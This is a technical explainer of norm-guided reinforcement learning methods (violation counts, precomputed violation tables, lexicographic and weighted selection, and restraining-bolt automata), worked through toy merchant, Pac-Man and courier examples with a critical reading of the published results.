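To make a duty weigh more, the designer has to split it. Suppose an agent has to be at work and at its mother's birthday party at the same time. Whichever it chooses, it leaves one obligation unmet, so the two choices tie. Neufeld's method for breaking such a tie, applied to this case, is to invent a second description of the more important duty:

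- at_work →C keeps_contract
- ⇒O keeps_contract

Going to the party now leaves two obligations unmet, and going to work leaves one. The new count gives the right result here, but only by accident. If a rule-writer splits careful driving into three duties (to signal, to check the mirrors and to keep a distance) and writes the duty not to run people over as one, careless driving can count three times as much as running someone over. Like the old count of rules, the new count depends on how someone wrote the norms, which has little to do with how bad the conduct is.

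The count also does not reflect how severe a violation is or how many acts in one step violate the same duty. If anything above 50 km/h counts as speeding, driving at 51 and driving at 150 each give a count of 1. Benevolent Pac-Man has only one duty, to be benevolent, so eating two ghosts in one step would leave the same one obligation unmet as eating one. Duration does affect the total penalty through the flag, because a breach that lasts ten steps incurs ten penalties. The total therefore depends on how finely the designer has divided time into steps.

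Neufeld gives every violation the same weight and leaves weighted violations to future work. Later work from the same group, summarized on the AI research news site AIhub, makes each norm a separate objective.

### Norms that lose to other norms

*Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995) distinguishes two ways an obligation can give way. Another obligation may cancel it, or a violation may overshadow it. In the murder example, committing the murder only overshadows the ban on murder. The ban still stands, and the gentle murderer has still broken it. The count handles this correctly, because the merchant who unloads under attack still has a count of 1 for being in a dangerous area at all.

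A cancelled obligation adds nothing to the violation count. In the hospital case, speeding therefore counts as 0 violations and keeping to the limit counts as 1, which is right for a driver who did nothing to cause the emergency.

A missing priority is dangerous for the same reason. If the rule-writer forgets to rank the two rules, they block each other. Speeding and not speeding then both have a count of 0, so the mistake doesn't show up in the learning signal.

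A conflict that the agent caused is harder. Suppose the driver knew in the morning that the child was ill and put off the trip to finish some deliveries. By evening the child is dying and the driver has to speed. The flag is zero in the evening because the speed limit no longer applies, and it was zero in the morning because no norm forbade delivering parcels. An agent trained on this signal will give both plans a norm value of 0 and choose between them by task reward, which favours the deliveries. If the agent repeats the same day a thousand times, it will never learn to leave earlier. (A norm about looking after sick children would help, but then somebody has to foresee the problem.)

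Neufeld suggests a small penalty for the overridden norm in such cases. If the emergency comes whatever the innocent driver does, this penalty lowers the norm value of every plan equally and changes no choice, provided that refusing to speed is still penalized more than speeding. But the penalty can cause harm when the agent can avoid the conflict by doing something worse. An ambulance that receives a small penalty whenever it speeds with a patient on board could learn not to pick up patients, unless another norm obliges it to.

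To penalize the agent only for conflicts it caused, the supervisor would need information about earlier events, which the current state doesn't contain. Simple cases are manageable in a simulator. In *NormGym*, agents can push one another into other cells, but a pushed agent's move never counts as a violation, because the program tracks who pushed whom. For the driver, somebody would have to add a label such as "delayed the trip" to the state and write norms that use it. Neufeld leaves the general problem open.

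### The precomputed violation table

Both the flag and the count require running the theorem prover at every training step, and most of these runs repeat earlier ones. The supervisor identifies a state only by its labels, so two states with the same labels always get the same verdict on the same action.

Neufeld uses this to do all the proving in advance. The result is a precomputed violation table, which the article calls a normative filter, although it filters nothing by itself. The idea borrows from shields, which engineers also build before training, and from the algorithm with which Neufeld and colleagues turned norms into temporal-logic formulas. The procedure is:

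1. List the labels that occur in at least one norm and ignore the rest.
2. Form every possible combination of these labels, from none of them to all of them.
3. For each combination and each action, treat the labels in the combination as true and all the others as false, and add the action as a fact.
4. Run the counting algorithm and store the result under that combination and action.

During training, the agent looks up the violation count in the table using the labels of its state and chosen action. The flag follows from the count, as before. The table can also replace the prover in filtering, since the least violating actions in a state are those with the lowest stored count.

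The table also holds correct counts for actions that the agent never tries in a given state, to the extent that the labels and norms are correct. In the dissertation's version, the agent records a count only for the actions it tries in training, so an untried action keeps its initial count of 0, which looks like perfect compliance.

Its weakness is size, because n relevant labels give 2^n combinations and the prover has to run once for each combination and action. In the merchant game, the first step of the procedure greatly reduces the number of combinations. The game's 38 labels would give about 275 billion, but the three pacifist norms mention only two labels, at_danger and attacked, which leaves four combinations.

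Pac-Man is a much worse case because its norms refer to positions. If every cell of the miniature 5-by-3 maze has one label for Pac-Man and one for the ghost, and another label records whether the ghost is scared, there are 31 labels and about 2.1 billion combinations. With five actions and 1.1 milliseconds per prover run, the average in the full maze, filling the table would take more than four months. But Pac-Man and the ghost can each be in only one place at a time, so at most 450 combinations can occur, and the prover could process those in a few seconds. Neufeld mentions leaving out impossible combinations, but the published algorithm does not do this. It would require some knowledge of the environment, which the supervisor does not otherwise need. The prover could instead run the first time each combination turns up, with the answer stored for later. The article discusses reusing old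 results in this way, but its algorithm computes everything up front.

For the pacifist merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds. The article compares training times with the prover and with the table:

| Training episodes | With the prover (ms) | With the table (ms) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 | 99.54% |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 | 6.87 | 99.54% |
| 1,500 | 2,258.94 | 10.40 | 99.53% |
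| 2,000 | 3,028.99 | 14.14 | 99.53% |
| 2,500 | 3,793.61 | 17.42 | 99.54% |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 | 99.54% |

Training with the table is more than 200 times as fast at every length, but the percentages leave out the 484 milliseconds it takes to build the table. With that included, the table saves about a third of the time at 500 episodes and 89% at 3,000. It breaks even after roughly 330 episodes, and the saving grows from there because the building time does not increase with the length of training.

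The unit in these figures may be wrong. At 3.34 milliseconds for 500 episodes, the merchant would cross the whole map, learning at every step, in under seven millionths of a second. Seconds would be more plausible, and the time spent building the table would then be negligible from the start. The percentages are the same either way. They come from one small game with a handful of norms, so they show how much time repeated proving takes there, but not whether anyone could build such a table for a car.

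The table also stores only counts, so an engineer who sees a 2 cannot tell which two obligations went unmet. Neufeld proposes switching the supervisor back on whenever the agent picks an action with a count above zero, and having it write a report on that state and all the available actions. The prover would then run only in those cases.

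## Combining the norm objective with the task objective

Each action has a task value, Q_T(s, a), and a norm value, Q_N(s, a). The norm value is 0 if the agent predicts no violations and negative if it predicts any. The action with the highest task value often doesn't have the highest norm value, so the designer has to supply a rule for choosing an action. Researchers at TU Wien have published four such rules.

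### Four rules

The simplest is the weighted sum, which Neufeld used in 2022. The agent multiplies the norm value by a fixed positive weight w, adds the task value and takes the action with the highest total:

choose the action a that maximizes Q_T(s, a) + w · Q_N(s, a)

The weight w sets how much task reward the agent must gain before it will commit a violation. With w = 8, it will commit one immediate violation for any gain of more than 8 points.

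The same paper also tries thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. A lexicographic order is the order of a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Here the norm value plays the part of the first letter. It also has a threshold C, a level above which further improvement no longer counts:

1. Keep the actions with the highest min(Q_N(s, a), C).
2. Among these, choose the action with the highest Q_T(s, a).

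With a threshold of C = −2, for example, the agent would treat actions with norm values of −2, −1 and 0 as equally good and choose among them by task value. Neufeld sets C to 0. Norm values never exceed 0, so this threshold has no effect, and the agent keeps only the actions with the highest norm value. The idea of using a threshold comes from 1998 work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. Neufeld follows a simplified version from 2011, which its inventors called naive.

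The rule in Neufeld's 2024 article puts the violation count between the two values:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N(s, a), learned from violation flags.
2. Among these, keep the actions with the lowest violation count in the current state.
3. Among these, choose the action with the highest Q_T(s, a), at random if several tie.

With this rule, the pacifist merchant learned to unload its goods instead of fighting. The rule's second step doesn't look ahead, though. Suppose a road forks and each branch leads to one deadlock after the same distance. The agent will have to break one rule on the left branch and four on the right. At the fork, both branches have the same norm value because each contains one flagged step, and neither turn breaks a rule yet. The task value therefore decides, and the agent takes the right branch if it is slightly faster.

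Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a TU Wien diploma thesis, drops the flag. The norm reward is minus the violation count, so the agent receives −3 for a step that breaks three norms, and the norm value estimates the discounted number of future violations. The selection rule has a tolerance τ:

1. Keep every action with Q_N(s, a) ≥ (highest norm value in s) − τ.
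2. Among these, keep every action whose task value is within τ of the best, and choose one at random.

The tolerance comes from a family of algorithms in Skalse, Hammond and colleagues' *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The simplest version uses the same tolerance for both steps, although it means a fraction of a violation in one and a fraction of a point in the other. Skalse and colleagues also allow a separate tolerance for each objective.

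### Three routes

A small example shows where the rules differ. It omits discounting, so values are plain totals. Route A earns 10 points and breaks three norms, all in one step. Route B earns 8 points and breaks one norm in each of two steps. Route C earns 2 points and breaks no norms.

| Route | Task reward | Norm total, flags | Norm total, counts | Weighted sum, flags | Weighted sum, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
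| A | 10 | −1 | −3 | 10 − w | 10 − 3w |
| B | 8 | −2 | −2 | 8 − 2w | 8 − 2w |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With flags, A beats B at every positive weight, and C beats A only when the weight is above 8. With counts, A is best below a weight of 2, B is best between 2 and 3, and C is best above 3. A designer who picks a weight of 5 therefore gets a fully compliant agent if the signal is counts, but an agent that breaks three norms if the signal is flags.

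Lexicographic selection picks C with either signal, provided that any tolerance is below 1. If route C is closed, an agent trained with flags takes A, which has one violating step while B has two. With counts and a tolerance below 1, the agent takes B, which has two violations while A has three. Under the 2024 rule, the agent also takes A, because the norm values of A and B differ, so it discards B in the rule's first step and never compares the counts.

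Neufeld proves that a maximally compliant policy minimizes the "expected non-compliance count", which likewise counts violating steps. Route A scores 1 and route B scores 2, although A breaks one more norm than B.

B is not always the better route. The three violations on A may be one careless act that a rule-writer split into three norms, which raises a count but doesn't change a flag. But Neufeld's objection to using counts as penalties, that somebody would have to find suitable magnitudes, is weaker under lexicographic selection, because nobody has to convert violations into points.

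### Why the size of the penalty drops out, and where it comes back

Neufeld's proof that any negative penalty p leads to the same maximally compliant policies is short. Let V_p(π, s) be the expected discounted total of penalties when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π:

V_p(π, s) = E[ R_p(s₀, a₀) + γ R_p(s₁, a₁) + γ² R_p(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Take a second negative penalty q.

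1. At every single step, R_p = (p/q) · R_q. If the action complies, both sides are 0. If it doesn't, the left side is p and the right side is (p/q) · q, which is also p.
2. A constant factor can move outside a sum and outside an expectation. So V_p(π, s) = (p/q) · V_q(π, s) for every policy and every state.
3. Both penalties are negative, so p/q is positive, and multiplying by a positive number preserves order. If no policy has a higher V_q than π* in any state, then no policy has a higher V_p than π* either.

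The argument holds only if every violating step is scaled by the same factor. Multiplying every violation count by 10 would therefore leave the ranking of the routes unchanged. Replacing flags with counts reverses the ranking of routes A and B, because A's total goes from −1 to −3 while B's stays at −2.

It also needs the norm objective to stand alone. In a weighted sum with a fixed weight, the agent maximizes

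V_T + w · V_p = V_T + w · |p| · V_₋₁

where V_T is the expected task reward and V_₋₁ is the norm total with a penalty of −1. Only the product of w and |p| matters. Take the three routes with flags and a weight of 5. With p = −1, route A scores 5, B scores −2 and C scores 2, so the agent takes A and breaks three norms. With p = −2, A scores 0, B scores −12 and C still scores 2, so the agent takes C. Doubling the penalty has turned a violating agent into a compliant one.

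Neufeld describes norm-guided reinforcement learning as effective whatever the size of the penalty. That holds for lexicographic selection without a tolerance. With a weighted sum, someone still has to find the right magnitude, but for the weight w instead of the penalty.

### Added penalties and sufficient weights

Maximizing a weighted sum of the task and norm rewards gives the same best policies as subtracting a penalty for each violation from the task reward. For any fixed policy, the expected total of R_T + w · R_N is the expected total of R_T plus w times the expected total of R_N. An ordinary agent that loses w points per violation therefore ranks all policies the same way as the weighted sum does. Alcaraz's objection that added penalties turn obligations into preferences applies equally to the weighted sum.

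The Vienna group has since gone back to simply subtracting a penalty for each broken norm from the task reward. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) do this in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, partly because it works with almost any learning algorithm.

What a designer wants to know is how large w has to be. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar answered this in 2021 for environments in which full compliance is possible. They proved that a sufficient weight exists and computed it with convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that finds every pair of totals (task reward and norm reward) that is best for some weight. Plotted with the norm total on the horizontal axis and the task total on the vertical one, these pairs are the corners of the upper edge of the set of possible outcomes. The calculation needs only two of them: the compliant corner,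 with norm total N* and task total T*, and the corner next to it, with totals N′ and T′. They tie at

w = (T′ − T*) / (N* − N′)

and the compliant policy wins at any higher weight. With flags, route B is not a corner because A beats it on both objectives. The neighbour of C is A, and the formula gives (10 − 2) / (0 + 1) = 8. With counts, the neighbour is B, and the formula gives (8 − 2) / (0 + 2) = 3. Route A ties with C at a lower weight, 8/3, so it needs no separate check.

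The method's value iteration needs the environment's transition probabilities, which Q-learning was supposed to make unnecessary, and the sets of corners can become very large. Neufeld's 2022 paper cites the result but doesn't report the weight used in its own experiments. For large environments, Neufeld and colleagues now search for penalties by training agents with different penalty values and examining the results. This approach matters more when there are several norms to rank.

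A sufficient weight becomes very large when an action has only a small chance of causing a violation. Suppose one action earns 8 points more than another but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a single violation. The expected norm totals differ by 0.001, so the weight has to exceed 8 / 0.001 = 8,000 before the agent prefers the safe action. At that point the weighted sum behaves like lexicographic selection, and the agent refuses even risks that most people would accept. The weighted sum is useful in practice mainly at weights below the sufficient one, where the designer can choose how much extra task reward justifies a given risk of violation.

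Even there, no weight can select some compromises. Suppose route B's reward is 5 instead of 8 and the norm objective uses counts. B beats A only when w is above 5 and beats C only when w is below 1.5, so no weight selects B. Yet a designer might well prefer B, which breaks fewer norms than A and earns more than C. Schiehl's rule with a tolerance of 2 does select B, because the agent keeps B and C in the first step and then takes the one with the higher reward.

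### Rewards that the agent will later refuse

The rules so far took the two values as given. How the agent learns the task value also matters, and one natural method causes a problem.

For example, a courier robot might come to a fork. The right path leads to a parcel worth 5 points, after which the trip ends. The left path leads to a yard with two parcels, of which the robot can take only one. One is in the open and worth 1 point. The other is worth 10 points but is behind a "no entry" sign, so fetching it breaks a norm. There is no discounting.

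Fetching the forbidden parcel has a norm value of −1, and everything else has a norm value of 0. That includes turning left, because the robot can still comply once it is in the yard.

Suppose the robot learns its task values with the ordinary Q-learning update, which assumes that it will take the most rewarding action in the next state. In the yard, that action is taking the forbidden parcel, so turning left gets a task value of 10 and turning right gets 5. The two turns tie on norm value, so lexicographic selection picks left for its higher task value. In the yard, the robot compares norm values again, rejects the forbidden parcel and takes the one worth 1 point. It breaks no norm, but it earns 1 point instead of the 5 it could have earned by turning right, and it will repeat the mistake on every trip.

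The same fault made filtered agents take late detours, but here it occurs in an agent that has learned its norms. Increasing the weight doesn't fix it, because in a weighted sum of separately learned values, turning left scores 10 + w · 0 and turning right scores 5 + w · 0, so the robot goes left at any weight. An agent with a single table and an added penalty of, say, 20 points avoids this mistake. It learns that the forbidden parcel is worth −10 and the yard is therefore worth 1, so it turns right. Weighted sums and added penalties give the same best policies, but this equivalence doesn't hold when two tables each take their own maximum.

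Skalse and colleagues avoid the trap by changing the maximum in the task update:

Q_T(s, a) ← Q_T(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q_T(s′, a′) − Q_T(s, a) ], with a′ only from K(s′)

Here K(s′) is the set of actions that the norm step keeps in the next state, which are those with a norm value within τ of the best. The norm table keeps the ordinary update because no objective ranks above the norm objective. For the courier, K in the yard contains only the open-parcel action. Turning left then has a task value of 1, so the robot turns right and earns 5.

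Programmers should be careful with the formula in the paper's main text, which uses the set of surviving actions for the current state s even though the maximum is over actions in the next state s′. The general version in the supplement uses s′, as the argument requires. Schiehl, who adopts the restricted update, copies the version with s.

Skalse and colleagues also prove their result for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If an agent selects actions lexicographically and learns with SARSA, its value estimates also stop including rewards from actions it rejects. For a weighted sum, the equivalent fix is to update both tables with the same next action, the one with the highest weighted total.

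Neufeld tested a cruder remedy, removing forbidden actions during training so that their rewards never enter the task values. The results in miniature Pac-Man suggest how much including those rewards can hurt performance. An agent that trained without norms and then played under a filter won 46.6% of its games and averaged 25 points. An agent that trained and played under the filter, with an extra ban on the power pellet to close the known loophole, won 81.2% and averaged 401 points.

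But an agent trained with the filter never tries a forbidden action, so the action's task value stays at its initial 0. That is higher than the value of many permitted moves, which is negative because the agent loses points as time passes. When Neufeld removed the filter from an agent trained this way, it ate a ghost in nearly half its games, even though that version had never been banned from the power pellet. The restricted update avoids this problem because the agent still tries forbidden actions in training and learns their norm values, and only stops relying on their rewards.

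Neufeld's articles suggest that the agent uses the ordinary update. In the 2024 article, this update takes a maximum over all the actions in the next state, and the agent must learn each Q-function individually before combining them. The 2022 paper says only that each reward function updates its own Q-function. If the program follows this description, its agents are maximally compliant but not necessarily the best of the maximally compliant agents, although the 2022 paper states that they are. The proof there covers the choice of action and assumes that the task values already reflect compliant behaviour later on. The code is public, and anyone who builds on it should check which actions the maximum in the task update ranges over. The weighted sum and the lexicographic rule produced identical results in the 2022 experiments, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because with a large weight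 both rules would have it.

### Strict priority and tolerance

Lexicographic selection without a tolerance ranks any improvement in the norm value, however small, above any amount of task reward. This is harmless in a deterministic game. When chance is involved, nearly every useful action slightly raises the risk of a violation, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that an agent may then ignore its task completely. Neufeld had already noted in 2024 that the method makes no allowance for tasks so important that the agent should carry on despite a violation.

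Skalse and colleagues saw something similar in a grid world with unsafe squares, where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction 10% of the time. Their lexicographic deep Q-network was the safest agent they tested, but it earned no reward. But two other lexicographic agents, which learned a policy directly instead of Q-values, earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the other agents.

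In a harder test, a simulated car had to cross a busy intersection, and every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach the destination more often. The paper describes this as failing gracefully, but someone who ranked avoiding collisions first because it matters most may disagree.

A tolerance softens the priority of the norm objective. Even a lookup table needs one, because two equally bad actions rarely have exactly equal estimates while the agent is still learning. Suppose fighting and unloading both bring one penalty of −1 with no violations afterwards. With a learning rate of 0.1, an action that the agent has tried 10 times has a norm value of −0.65, and one that it has tried 20 times has a norm value of −0.88. Without a tolerance, the agent picks the action it has tried less often, and neither the count nor the task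 value affects the choice until both estimates have settled. Fully compliant actions don't have this problem in a table that starts at 0, because their norm value stays at 0.

For small lookup tables, Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. Among the conditions are that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the tolerance is positive but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state. They concede that this last condition is strong, since nobody knows the gaps in advance. Read literally, it can't hold for norms, because compliant actions often share a norm value of exactly 0, which makes the smallest gap 0, and no positive tolerance is smaller than that. Presumably they mean the smallest gap between values that differ.

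They also guarantee that, for any tolerance τ, the agent's total on the first objective will in the limit fall short of the best possible total by at most τ / (1 − γ). This bound is larger than τ because the agent may lose up to τ at every step, and these losses add up. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall can reach 1, as much as one immediate violation.

A tolerance of 1 or more would defeat the purpose, because the agent could then commit one violation at every step and stay within the limit, even in a state where it could comply fully.

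Like a weight, a fixed tolerance depends on the units of the penalty. If the penalty is −0.1 instead of −1, a tolerance of 0.5 covers five violations instead of half of one. Skalse and colleagues suggest a proportional tolerance, τ = σ · |highest norm value in s|, with σ between 0 and 1, which makes the choice of penalty irrelevant again. This tolerance is zero in states where full compliance is possible and grows as the highest norm value gets worse. That suits norms fairly well but doesn't help an agent that avoids taking even a first small risk. Schiehl prints the proportional formula without the absolute value. Norm values are negative or zero, so the tolerance would then be negative whenever violations are unavoidable, and no action would pass the first step.

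### One violation now or two later

Neufeld designed the 2024 rule to compare norm values before the immediate violation count because an agent that always takes the action with the fewest violations now may end up with more later. Neufeld shows this with a map that has four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant can either enter the second, which breaks the norm once more but leads to no further violations, or walk around it and then have to cross two others.

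The trained merchant walked into the second area, even though it could have made a compliant move, and unloaded its goods when the bandits attacked. It broke a norm once to avoid breaking it twice. One run on one map is enough to show that the method can produce this behaviour.

The decision depends on discounting, however, and the article doesn't state the discount factor for this run. Say that entering the area costs 1 now and that the two later violations lie m and n steps further on. The merchant should enter if

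γ^m + γ^n > 1

With γ = 0.9 and later violations 5 and 8 steps further on, the left side is 0.59 + 0.43 = 1.02, and the merchant enters. If the road is longer and both violations are one step further away, the sum falls to 0.53 + 0.39 = 0.92. The merchant then takes the detour and commits two violations instead of one, even though the norms are the same. With γ = 0.99, both later violations could be 60 steps away and the merchant would still enter.

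Discounting can make an agent prefer endless norm violations later to a single violation now. A violation at every step for ever, starting t steps from now, has a discounted total of γ^t / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and t = 22, this comes to 0.98, which is less than the value of 1 for a single immediate violation. A tolerance makes the agent even more short-sighted. With τ = 0.1, a single violation 22 or more steps ahead has a discounted value below the tolerance, so the agent ignores it when choosing a path. This does no harm if the agent can still turn back later, but it can if the path is irreversible.

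A designer can reduce the problem by discounting norms less than points. The framework of Skalse and colleagues gives each objective its own discount factor. In a task that always ends, the factor for the norms can be 1, so that a violation counts the same whenever it happens. Neufeld's definitions use a single factor for both objectives.

Some designers won't want strategic violations. Entering one forbidden area to avoid two others seems sensible for a merchant, but few people would accept a robot that injures one person to avoid injuring two others later. Running the filter on top of the trained agent would prevent strategic violations, provided its rules define which moves count as entering danger. The filter keeps only the actions with the fewest immediate violations, so on the four-area map it would send the merchant around the second area and into the other two.

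## Ranked norms, deadlines and norms that change

The selection rules described so far treat the norms as one block. A violation count gives every norm the same weight, so the designer can make one norm matter more only by splitting it into several. The supervisor's logic also can't express time. It checks each step against the labels of the current state, which don't show whether a merchant who has to visit the market before sundown has already been there.

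*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses norms that depend on time. It replaces the theorem prover with a normative restraining bolt, a set of automata that track the agent's history and penalize it whenever it breaks a norm.

### From a norm to an automaton

The term "restraining bolt" comes from Star Wars, where the device makes a droid obey. De Giacomo and colleagues first used the term in 2019 for a method that rewards a learning agent when its behaviour satisfies a temporal-logic formula. In the normative version, each formula describes a violation, and the agent receives a penalty when its behaviour satisfies one.

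The formulas use linear temporal logic, applied to runs that end. ◇p means that p holds at some point. p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that. The bolt covers three kinds of norm:

| Kind of norm | Example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: α whenever β | Unload when attacked | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance: after β, keep α true until δ | After entering a school zone, stay below 30 km/h until it ends | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
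| Achievement: after β, make α true at least once before δ | After being at home, visit the market before sundown | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

A known algorithm converts each formula into a finite automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. At every step, the labels and the agent's action determine the automaton's next move. The violation is complete when the automaton enters its final state.

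For the market deadline, the formula is ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)). Its automaton needs three states, which can be called idle, pending and violated:

- From idle, it moves to pending if the merchant is at home in daylight, and to violated if the merchant is at home after dark. Otherwise it stays idle.
- From pending, it moves to violated as soon as the sun is down, and back to idle if the merchant is at the market in daylight. Otherwise it stays pending.
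- On reaching violated, it issues the penalty and returns to idle at once.

Here is a trip on which the merchant arrives late, with a penalty of 50:

| Step | Situation | Automaton | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At home, daylight | Pending | 0 |
| 2 to 8 | In the forest, daylight | Pending | 0 |
| 9 | In the forest, sun down | Violated, then idle | −50 |
| 10 | In the forest, sun down | Idle | 0 |
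| 11 | At the market, sun down | Idle | 0 |

If the merchant had reached the market at step 8, the automaton would have returned to its idle state and the merchant would have received no penalty at sundown. Step 9 would have been too late, because a pending automaton moves to the violated state at sundown wherever the merchant is.

The agent has to learn separate values for each state of the automaton. For example, a merchant in a forest cell just before dark is about to lose 50 points if its deadline is still pending, but not if it has already been to the market. The agent's state therefore has to include the game state and the state of every automaton. Three automata with three states each can multiply the number of states by 27, which is a serious problem for a lookup table. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues combined bolts with deep neural networks.

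The automaton must return to idle after a violation because "at some point" stays true forever once it is true. Without the reset, the pacifist merchant would violate the ban on dangerous areas in the first one, which it can't avoid, and would then get the same penalty whether or not it entered the second. For a maintenance norm, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation instead of the initial state. The duty then stays in force until its deadline, and the agent is penalized for every step of the breach.

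Under the formula for the market deadline, a merchant at home after dark triggers the norm and breaks it in the same step, so staying home overnight would incur a 50-point penalty at every step. A single penalty per missed day would require a different trigger.

In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues trained merchants for 5,000 episodes on each of three sets of norms. With a penalty of 50 for missing the deadline, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and reached the market in time. The pacifist merchant was penalised 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when attacked. It unloaded in the first dangerous area and walked around the second, although the game had to force it to keep moving towards the market. The environmentally friendly merchant lost 100 for cutting wood but regained the 100 if it was carrying no wood. It cut wood once.

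These automata can refer directly to actions such as cutting wood, which the group's earlier temporal-logic formulas could not. Each automaton also fits in a small table, so no theorem prover has to run during training. But the designer loses the prover's chains of counts-as rules. The bolt handles obligations, prohibitions and permissions, but without those rules someone would have to work out by hand which labels and actions count as a lack of benevolence.

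### Why the bolt punishes violations

Rewarding an agent for complying with a conditional norm differs from penalizing it for violations. In logic, "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is true whenever no pedestrians are there. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the bolt's inventors, points out that an agent rewarded for satisfying this rule also earns the reward on an empty road. It may then learn to prolong its run instead of reaching its destination.

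The 2024 paper shows with a small example that sometimes no reward works. A merchant is in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree on the road ahead. It earns 50 points for each item it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. The norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives r points for every step at which it isn't in breach. It has three plans:

- Obey: take the ore, leave the wood and reach the market after ten steps.
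- Disobey: take both, and lose one payment of r at the tree.
- Stall: stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts the game ends with a loss of 50 points.

With a discount factor γ, obeying beats disobeying if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. Obeying beats stalling if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ · (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With γ = 0.9, r has to be above 103.14 and below 59.99, which is impossible. Any reward large enough to protect the tree also makes it worthwhile to stand among the bandits for five extra steps.

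A lower discount factor would help. With γ = 0.8, obeying is the best of the three plans for any reward between about 76 and 123. But the designer may already have tuned γ for the task, and it would be strange to make an agent more short-sighted so that it follows a norm about trees.

Penalizing the merchant for cutting wood, without rewarding compliance, removes the conflict. The penalty must still exceed 103.14 to deter the merchant from taking the wood, but it has no upper limit, because stalling now earns nothing and ends with the loss of 50 points.

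### Turning a ranking into weights

The first version of the bolt left the size of each penalty to trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced trial and error with a calculation in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning). Their ordered bolts keep the automata but give each norm its own reward, −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and its own table of norm values. The agent chooses actions by a weighted sum with one weight per norm, and these weights replace the old penalties.

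Separate objectives remove a weakness of the violation flag, because a step that breaks five norms now receives five penalties. They also allow a clear definition of the agent's goal. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy has a better value for any norm from any state. They prove that such a policy minimizes the discounted number of violations of each norm. The proof is short because a norm's value is minus the expected discounted number of its violations, so maximizing one minimizes the other.

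Such a policy may not exist, but the authors prove that it does if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms at once. This condition rules out dilemmas but doesn't require full compliance to be possible. For example, when bandits attack the pacifist merchant in an area it had to enter, unloading is the best action for both of its norms. The condition fails when a merchant has to reach the market by sundown and also stay out of danger, but the only road leads through a dangerous area. Leaving home is best for the first norm, while staying there is best for the second.

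For such cases, the designer ranks the norms. Among the policies that are best for the top norm, the agent should follow one that is best for the second norm, and so on down the ranking. This is lexicographic selection applied to whole policies. An algorithm then searches for weights such that optimizing an ordinary weighted sum produces that policy.

Suppose the merchant has three plans, with no discounting:

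| Plan | Task reward | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short road | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rich road | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The deadline ranks first, which eliminates staying near home. The ban on danger ranks second, which leaves the short road. With weights d for the deadline and x for danger, the short road has to beat both alternatives:

- It beats the rich road if 2 − x > 8 − 2x, so x must be above 6.
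- It beats staying home if 2 − x > −d, so d must be above x − 2.

The smallest weights that work are therefore just above 6 for danger and just above 4 for the deadline. The deadline ranks higher but has the lower weight because the task reward already gives the merchant a reason to go to market. These weights measure how much pressure is needed on this map, not how important each norm is. If the rich road gave 80 points instead of 8, the weights would have to rise above 78 and 76, even though the ranking was the same.

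On a real map, the program gets the candidate combinations of task and norm values from convex hull value iteration, as in the calculation of a single sufficient weight, and picks the combination that the ranking puts first. Linear programming then finds the weights with the smallest sum for which this combination scores higher than every other by at least a small margin. Without the margin, the short and rich roads would tie at x = 6, and the agent might take either. The published proof that the resulting policy respects the ranking sets the margin to zero, which would allow such ties, but the linear program uses a positive margin.

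The computation is very slow because the number of combinations can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and the automata multiply the number of states. With 5 actions and 10 states, there are already almost 10 million combinations. Once the computation finishes, it has found the values of the desired policy, so a designer could in principle read off the policy and skip the training.

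Someone without the transition probabilities that this algorithm needs could instead rank the norms by lexicographic selection, comparing one norm table after another. This requires no weights but brings back the difficulties with tolerances and chance. The paper describes the weighted sum as only one way to solve the problem it defines.

### What the merchants did

Neufeld and colleagues computed weights for three sets of norms and trained a merchant on each, for 10,000 episodes on the first and 5,000 on the others:

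| Norms | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sundown (ranked first); stay out of danger | 15.5; 57.5 | Crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived in time |
| Stay out of danger; unload if attacked there | 2.9; 67.7 | Unloaded in the first area and avoided the second |
| Don't cut wood; permission to cut it when carrying none, from step 15 | 88.1; −88.1 | Passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then stopped |

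In the first case, the merchant gave up a more profitable route through the second dangerous area. With only the ban on danger, it circled near its home until the episode ended. As in the example, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller weight, with the deadline at about a quarter of the weight of the ban. For a small grid and two norms, computing the weights took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor with up to 256 GB of memory.

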